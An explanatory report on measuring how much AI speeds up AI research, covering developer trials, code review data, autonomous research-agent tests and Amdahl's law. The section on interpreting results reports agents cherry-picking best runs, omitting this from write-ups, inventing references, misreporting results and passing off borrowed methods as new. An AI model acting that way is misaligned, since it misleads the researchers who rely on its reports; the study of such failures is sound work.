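AI might save more by shortening sound experiments than by preventing bugs. If 50 of the company's 70 per cent goes to ideas that turn out not to work, stopping each of those runs halfway would free 25 per cent of its computing. Philly's records suggest that people often train longer than they need to. About three quarters of the completed jobs that Jeon and colleagues could check came within 0.1 per cent of their best result after 40 per cent of the planned training. On average, that last 0.1 per cent took 62 per cent of a job's GPU time.

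Stopping an experiment early can also mean discarding a good idea, because some techniques only work in larger models. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. The interviewees disagreed about how much better AI could get at choosing and designing experiments. One thought that many people are already good at it and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, and that abundant AI labour might find more of them.

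## How much work does it take to check and merge AI-written code?

An agent can write a change to a shared codebase in minutes, but somebody still has to explain the task, wait for the agent, then read, test and correct what it wrote. A colleague reviews the change, and the author fixes whatever the reviewer objects to before anyone merges it. Forecasts that start from a measured coding uplift include this work only in the amount people do now.

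### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

The most careful measurement of the code author's part of this work is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

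Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the draw, AI couldn't make them look more productive just by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

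The developers finished 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They reported their own time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. The trial therefore covers the developers' work from the first prompt to the merge, but not the reviewers' time.

Developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 per cent.

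The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of their own speedup a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. This is a problem for forecasts that rely on staff surveys. Dividing the fourfold speedup in Anthropic's April 2026 survey by 1.5 would leave about 2.7, though nobody knows whether the same correction applies to other people using much better tools.

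Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time, and 84 hours were good enough to analyse. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4 per cent waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more.

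These shares imply that a task that takes an hour without AI takes about 71 minutes with it, including six minutes of reviewing and cleaning up AI's code and three of waiting. The other 62 minutes, which include prompting, are slightly more than the whole task would have taken without AI. Reviewing and cleaning up the code can therefore explain only part of the slowdown. This calculation is rough because the recordings cover only 74 of the tasks.

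Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They did this extra checking before submitting their work for review, and after that the changes made with AI needed about as much further work as changes made without it.

The researchers found some evidence for five causes of the slowdown:

- developers expected too much of AI
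- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- AI's output was unreliable
- AI didn't know the projects' unwritten conventions.

They warned that small new projects could see a large speedup. In AI research, a script for a single experiment resembles a small new project, while a company's main training code is more like the projects in the trial.

### Why METR changed the experiment

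METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

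The later results correspond to speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. Both intervals include zero, so the results alone don't rule out that AI made no difference. METR still thought AI probably helped more than these figures suggest, because many developers now refused to work without it. Some declined to take part in the trial, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

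A made-up example shows how much this could matter. A developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours by hand or two hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup of 2.8 times. If the developer submitted only the first eight, the trial would show no speedup.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to risk working without AI. But a participant in the first trial, which paid the higher rate, also admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The 19 per cent slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic as well.

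Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. In early 2025, developers often waited for the AI to answer, but by the end of the year some worked on something else while an agent ran. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, it isn't obvious how much of that hour to count toward each task.

METR (2026) concluded in a progress report that recent models cause "material acceleration", but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR (2026) has also continued to use surveys, and in early 2026 it asked 349 technical workers about their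 use of AI, aiming to measure how much more value they create with it rather than how much faster they work.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Many coding benchmarks count an AI's change as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, the people responsible for the code, called *maintainers*, decide whether to accept a change. In March, METR (2026) compared the two standards using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without being told which changes came from AI.

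The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR scored the AI models relative to that figure. A model whose changes maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

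Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, so they were lenient in that respect.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works. METR looked for this error in a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, and found it in only one of 27 issues.

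A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes 50 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when automated tests judged its code and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR found strong evidence that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon, though its exact numbers are uncertain because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

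A sixfold gap is a little over two and a half doublings. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months, so the gap would equal about nine months of progress. If the gap stays constant, a forecaster can account for it by requiring a longer time horizon for an Automated Coder. A fixed allowance would be too small if the gap were growing. METR found some evidence that it was, but most of the difference disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

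The study also doesn't measure how much human work a rejected change requires. Each agent had one attempt, whereas the human-written changes had already been through review. A maintainer who asked for tidier code might get it from the agent ten minutes later. METR thought better instructions could fix many of the problems. It suggested a future study should compare how long people and agents take to reach a finished change, including revisions.

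Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They marked some requirements as *blockers*, meaning they wouldn't merge a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many requirements it meets and how important they are.

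One of the tasks asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it for only the first line of multi-line warnings and printed the rest the old way. The program's output is the same either way, so a test of the output would miss this integration problem. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, the other lines will still go to the old place.

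Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and less explicit instructions than the previous version. For example, an agent may have to notice that the bug it has just fixed also occurs in a similar part of the code. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 per cent for its newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

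Fable's score of 49.1 per cent isn't the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change that passes every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share that passes is at least as high as the score. So at most about 51 per cent of Fable's attempts failed a blocker, and these were difficult tasks. The code that the projects originally merged wasn't perfect either. Cognition's reference answer differs from it in 80 per cent of the tasks, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle cases that the original code didn't handle.

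### Twice as many changes

Benchmarks can't show how a company responds when its developers start producing far more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

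Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared how each developer's output changed after adopting it with how their colleagues' output changed over the same months. They estimated a speedup of about 1.5 times at April 2026 levels of AI use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so AI may or may not have caused it.

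The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. To keep commenting on 39 per cent of pull requests, each reviewer would have needed to comment on about twice as many. Instead, the company accepted less human checking per change and relied more on AI reviewers. Human review also slowed. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author.

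The lighter checking didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change stayed flat. But reversions are a narrow measure, because people often leave a faulty change in place and repair it later. He and colleagues estimated that AI use raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes may be repairs to AI-written code, or to old bugs that developers now had time for. In the two weeks after AI-written code was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code, which is weak evidence that the extra fixes weren't repairs to AI-written code. None of these measures would detect working code that will be hard to change later.

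*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides similar data on projects closer to AI research. It covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, where 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the period. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces, the same as before coding agents came into use. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the share of pull requests reviewed by someone else fell from an already low 50 per cent or so in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

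Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

These results don't conflict with those of He and colleagues, because a team can merge twice as much code without releasing software twice as often. Suppose a team publishes a new version every two weeks and now puts 40 changes into it instead of 20. If users get twice as many improvements in each version, counting releases understates the team's progress. Counting merges would overstate it if the extra 20 changes were internal charts and repairs to last week's code. The download figures suggest that users gained less than the coding activity implies, although downloads also depend on how much new software people want.

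Neither releases nor merged code is a good measure of AI research. Most code for experiments is never released, so a count of releases would miss it. A count of merged code, such as Anthropic's figure of an eightfold rise per person, weights code for useful and pointless experiments equally. The study by He and colleagues does show that a company can avoid a backlog of unreviewed code by checking each change less. A forecast based on that company's output would account for the time people still spent on review, but not for any repairs the company had put off.

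### Is research code cheap to verify?

AI-written code needs less human checking when the AI can check it first. Greenblatt separates software tasks that are easy to verify with few resources from those that aren't. On an easily verified task, an agent can write tests, run them repeatedly and fix whatever fails, so it can still finish after making many bad decisions.

Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 AI could succeed about half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, as long as they didn't need new ideas. He thought this time horizon was around 20 times as long as AI's time horizon on METR's tasks. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thought the time horizon was a half to a third as long as for METR's tasks. By these rough estimates, AI's time horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on the most easily checked software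 tasks as on a typical task at an AI company.

His own experiments showed a similar contrast. With an hour or two of initial instructions from him, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large, easily checked software projects, though the code was of low quality. He also gave it an AI research task, chosen to be easy to check, that involved improving something experts had already optimised. There it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It struggled to find good ideas and decide which to pursue, and it spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish.

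Greenblatt thinks relatively little AI research is clearly easy to verify. A faster version of a known method is often easy to verify, because an agent can compare its results with the slower version's on a small test. Well-specified internal tools often are too, as are experiments with prompts when there is a cheap benchmark. Optimising a full-scale training run usually isn't easy to verify, because only an expensive run can show whether the change works. Other research code is hard to check because somebody has to judge whether the experiment was set up sensibly.

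The opening example contains both kinds of work. The code that sorted the passages was correct and would have passed a test. Testing the order in which the passages reached the model would have exposed the fault within seconds, but somebody had to think of writing that test. Only a training run could show whether the new ordering makes a better model.

If AI keeps improving fastest at tasks that are easy to check, researchers will spend a growing share of their time on tasks that are harder to check. Greenblatt expected that a company whose AI excelled only at easily checked tasks would speed up moderately and then quickly run into some other limit.

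He wasn't confident about how much research is easy to check, though, and companies may find ways to increase that share. They could also change what research they do. He thought that if AI became vastly better than people at easily verified tasks, it might speed up progress enormously through very small experiments, even if it got no better at the expensive ones that companies rely on now.

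## Can AI agents run a research project from idea to checked result?

If AI agents fixed their own bugs, repeated failed runs and checked their results, that work would speed up along with the coding, and forecasts would not need to count it separately. In 2026 several groups tested how close agents were to this by giving them whole research projects. By the middle of the year, agents could do most of the coding and debugging, but they were much worse at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Some agents also claimed successes that people then had to disprove.

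### Four tests on whole projects

In InnovationEval, Epoch AI tested whether two agents could match a discovery that people had already made (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to find a new way to improve a language model after its main training. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

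In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent before the answer was public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data differ from the data it was trained on. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

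In the other two tests, the agents also had to come up with the ideas. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a set-up called ResearchArena to give three commercial coding agents broad topics such as computer vision, and collected 117 papers from them. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI generate ideas by combining existing papers, and pursued four of them.

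| Test | Models | Budget per project | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trehan and Chopra, January | Gemini 2.5 Pro; Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 for coding | 6 hours on one GPU | The researchers, then conference reviewers | Three of four projects failed |
| Zhang and colleagues, May | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | About $9 and 4–13 hours on average | AI reviewers with access to the code, then the researchers | No paper good enough for a leading conference |
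| Kirgis and colleagues, July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 days, $3,000 of model use, $100 or $500 of GPU time | Authors of the original papers | Both rejected, with 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Owen and Bye, October | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,000 GPU-hours | Gain compared with SDPO's | At best 15% of SDPO's gain |

### Coding and debugging

In the January test, agents often abandoned the idea when the code proved difficult. One project combined a model of a changing environment with a new planning method. Training was 1 per cent complete when the agent hit a time limit. The agent treated the slow run as a fault and rewrote the program around a simpler, standard method, so the program no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra saw this kind of drift in three of the four projects.

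Six months later, with newer models, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering their two projects needed. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. People had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the test, nine of eleven researchers had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

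Code that runs can still fail to test what it was meant to test. In about a quarter of the ResearchArena papers, the experiments departed from the agent's plan, for example by leaving out a promised comparison with another method.

InnovationEval provides a harder test of implementation, because Epoch also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and so didn't need to invent anything. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the exercise by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the paper's score even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

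One of the researchers interviewed in 2024 asked how to tell a bad method from bad code when an agent reports a failure. SDPO does work, so Fable 5.1's failure with it was probably due to the code or the settings, but if the idea had been new, nobody would have known whether the idea or the code was at fault.

### Choosing experiments

The agents' first ideas were often good. Both graders in the July test said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. Each time, they started with their most ambitious idea, so after dropping the earlier ones they were left with the weakest.

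The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and didn't try a new one in the 110 hours it had left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to design couldn't exist. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

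Both agents finished with about 60 per cent of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check their budgets at any time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and this agent spent its money too quickly. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It did find a suitable real-world dataset, whereas the first agent on that project had mostly worked without one.

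More computing power doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one agent's projects on more powerful chips, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They also compared Claude Code's papers with those from FARS, an automated research system that reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper. Claude Code's papers cost around a hundredth as much and received a higher average score from an AI reviewer.

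Agents do much better when they have a number to improve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that searched for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Results can be erratic even on tasks with a clear score. In *ResearchGym*, an agent based on GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only one of 15 attempts. But in a single run it surpassed the solution from a paper that a leading conference had singled out for praise in 2025.

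### Interpreting results and claiming success

Both agents in InnovationEval repeated almost the same training run many times and reported the best scores. If a method has no effect and luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like an improvement. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

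This is why Epoch's headline figure is lower than Sol's results first suggested. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. The method also slowed training. When Epoch compared scores after similar training time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents described their methods as new in their write-ups, although they had largely taken them from existing work.

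Zhang and colleagues compared each ResearchArena paper with the code and logs behind it, and found large differences between agents.

| Share of papers with | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the records | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| References that don't exist or have false details | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 41% | 26% | 82% |
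| Experiments that depart from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex was the most honest of the three agents, but it often ran small pilot studies that could prove little. An agent can therefore avoid false claims and still leave most of the testing of an idea to someone else.

The agents in the July test were also honest. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or invented results in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught it each time. In another case, a repeat experiment seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Agents can therefore do some verification, but these agents were bad at deciding what to do after a check went against them.

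For example, each agent could send its draft to a second AI agent that reviewed it like a conference referee. These reviewers caught many of the faults that the human graders later found, and none recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they kept the weak data and experiments. The reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale. It sorted the failures in 800 research runs on 100 tasks into 45 patterns. The common limitation was that agents didn't check their output against their findings and revise it when the two disagreed.

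The July test can't show whether AI reviewers recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers. ResearchArena gives some reason to doubt that they do. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Zhang and colleagues infer from its reviews that it would also have accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference's human reviewers had rejected. AI reviewers that could open the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers an average of 0.85 points lower out of 10.

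Outsiders often can't open those records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 working systems for automated research and found a "verification gap". Twenty came with published code, but only nine came with the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run. Only nine reported any way of checking that their findings were new. Ding and colleagues treat the figures as a rough guide, partly because the people classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty checks. The gap matters less inside companies, which can keep full records of their own agents' work, but somebody still has to read them.

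The time people spend checking for each sound result depends on how often an agent's claims are correct. If a researcher needs four hours to check a finished project and half of the projects are sound, each sound one takes eight hours of checking. If only one in ten is sound, it takes 40 hours. A faster agent doesn't change these figures, but it produces more projects to check. Better AI reviewers could reduce the hours per sound result by discarding bad projects before a person sees them.

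### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

When an agent fails at a whole project, it can be hard to tell whether it chose the wrong experiments or carried them out badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these causes by dividing the work between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the result. The Researcher never sees the code. It uses the report to choose the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

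TasteVal has eight tasks, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to take the Researcher's place under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its standard.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

*compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needs to reach a score / GPU time the model needs to reach the same score*

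Because the model and the expert rarely finish with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passes after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passes after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

GPT-4, from 2023, has a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 4.8, the model that failed in the July test, has 0.84. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has 2.3, so it needs less than half as much GPU time as the best human expert. The 95 per cent interval for that estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

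Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Models' scores at the end of the 40 hours have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of a speedup. Models are improving faster at reaching an expert's result early than at going beyond it.

The multiplier covers only some of the overhead. A failed run lowers it by using GPU time, but time that the Coder spends finding a bug while the GPU is idle counts only towards the 120-hour limit. To see whether this division of labour distorts the results, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, hardly different from 0.84, so writing and debugging its own code didn't make it noticeably less efficient with the GPU.

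The models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This weakness matters less in TasteVal than it would at an AI company, because its tasks have reliable scores that usually take less than ten minutes to compute.

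Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and the scores in four of the tasks, so the models had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scores visible. If the multiplier does double every three months, halving it would set a model back by only about three months, a much smaller problem than being unable to work without a score.

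None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The tasks may not require invention, in which case the results are weak evidence about whether a model could have discovered SDPO.

Jaffe and Sherburn put these results into the AI Futures Model, which multiplies experiment throughput by research taste. The chance that improvements in taste alone could keep speeding up progress rises from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill grows as fast in large company experiments as in small ones with quick, clear scores. The calculation does not account for checks that take longer at a company than in TasteVal, for example three weeks rather than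 ten minutes.

### Will the failures last?

The failed projects are good evidence that, in mid-2026, a company couldn't give AI agents an open-ended question and use the answer without checking it. The same weaknesses appeared with different models, software and graders. A lack of money doesn't explain them well either, since the two July agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They used nearly all of their six days, but both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

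These tests are weaker evidence about how far agents are from doing useful research. InnovationEval compares agents with one paper, and the July test compares them with two. All three papers came from research that had gone well, but most human ideas fail too. The July papers also took their authors months and far more GPU time than the agents got. A fairer test would give the same question and budget to researchers who hadn't already answered it.

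The July graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They published the reviews and, where they could, the logs, so that others could check their interpretation.

Public models may also be weaker at this work than the ones AI companies use internally. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Epoch did test Fable 5, and if the version it tested had the same limits, they partly explain the model's poor result.

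The tests also go out of date quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, one of the ResearchArena models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.7 times that of Opus 4.8. These gains came on tasks with clear scores, so we can't infer from them whether Opus 5.5 would have given up on its ideas as quickly as Opus 4.8 did.

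Companies also don't have to leave an agent alone for six days. A researcher who checked in after five hours could have told the personas agent to return to its other ideas or use better data, which might have saved most of a week. With this kind of supervision, agents do the coding and debugging, and people keep the shorter but harder job of steering and checking. A forecast based on a company's measured speedup would become too optimistic if agents started many more projects and each still needed at least as much supervision.

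The latest broad evidence on how quickly the need for supervision might shrink is METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of its title describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

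In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations that METR could use to test AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from zero useful designs, because the score would be the same whether models were one generation away from a useful design or several.

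## How much can one slow task hold back the whole?

If a company's AI agents code well but choose experiments badly, its research will speed up less than its coding, because people still have to do the slow tasks, such as choosing experiments. Amdahl's law, which a critic used against AI 2027, shows how much the slow tasks limit the overall speedup if every project needs the same mix of work as before. If researchers can change the mix, the slow tasks hold them back less.

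### An invented week

Suppose a share p of a job's time goes to a task that AI makes s times as fast. That task now takes p/s of the original time, and the rest still takes 1 − p, so:

*speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)*

If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s is. If AI speeds up several tasks by different amounts, the new total time, as a fraction of the original, is the sum of each task's original share divided by its own speedup.

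The table applies this to an invented 40-hour week. It counts only the hours a researcher works, so it leaves out a night spent waiting for a run to finish.

| Task | Hours without AI | Writing 10x | Writing and debugging 10x | Writing 10x, debugging 3x, analysis 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (30%) | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Debugging (20%) | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Tending runs (15%) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
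| Analysis and checking (20%) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Everything else (15%) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 29.2 | 22 | 21.2 |
| Speedup | | 1.37 | 1.82 | 1.89 |

If a forecaster counts both writing and debugging as "coding" and assumes that AI makes all of it ten times as fast, the forecast speedup is 1.82. If AI speeds up only the writing, the actual speedup is 1.37, so the forecast is a third too high. But modest help with several tasks can make up for slower debugging, as the last column shows.

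By then, tending runs and everything else take up 12 of the 21.2 hours. Speeding up AI code writing from ten times to a hundred times would save only about another hour and raise the overall speedup to 1.99. Halving the time for tending runs would save three hours and raise it to 2.2.

It is unclear what speedup to assume for debugging. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, which the company says would normally have taken two to three days. That is roughly a tenfold speedup in working hours, but it is a single case that Anthropic chose to publish. The fault also had obvious symptoms, unlike the reshuffled passages in the opening example.

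The calculation also leaves out new work that AI creates. If the researcher in the last column spent five hours a week reading what her agents had done, her speedup would fall from 1.89 to 1.53. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which also takes time.

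### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher needs the same amount of code as before. But if code becomes ten times as quick to write, she could keep spending 12 hours a week on it and test variations that used to take too much work. The benefit depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If she divides her time as well as possible, a CES function gives:

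*speedup = (p₁ × s₁^(σ−1) + p₂ × s₂^(σ−1) + …)^(1/(σ−1))*

Each p is a task's share of the week before AI, and each s is the speedup on that task. When σ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes the *Cobb-Douglas function*, which raises each speedup to the power of the task's share and multiplies the results. Writing code ten times as fast then gives an overall speedup of 10^0.3, or about 2.

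| What AI speeds up | σ = 0 (Amdahl) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 10x | 1.37 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Writing and debugging 10x | 1.82 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
| Writing 10x, debugging 3x, analysis 1.5x | 1.89 | 2.20 | 2.70 |

If the mix of tasks is fixed, the broader but weaker help in the last row is worth slightly more than tenfold help with writing and debugging. At the higher elasticities, it is worth less than the tenfold help, because the researcher can shift her time towards whatever AI does best.

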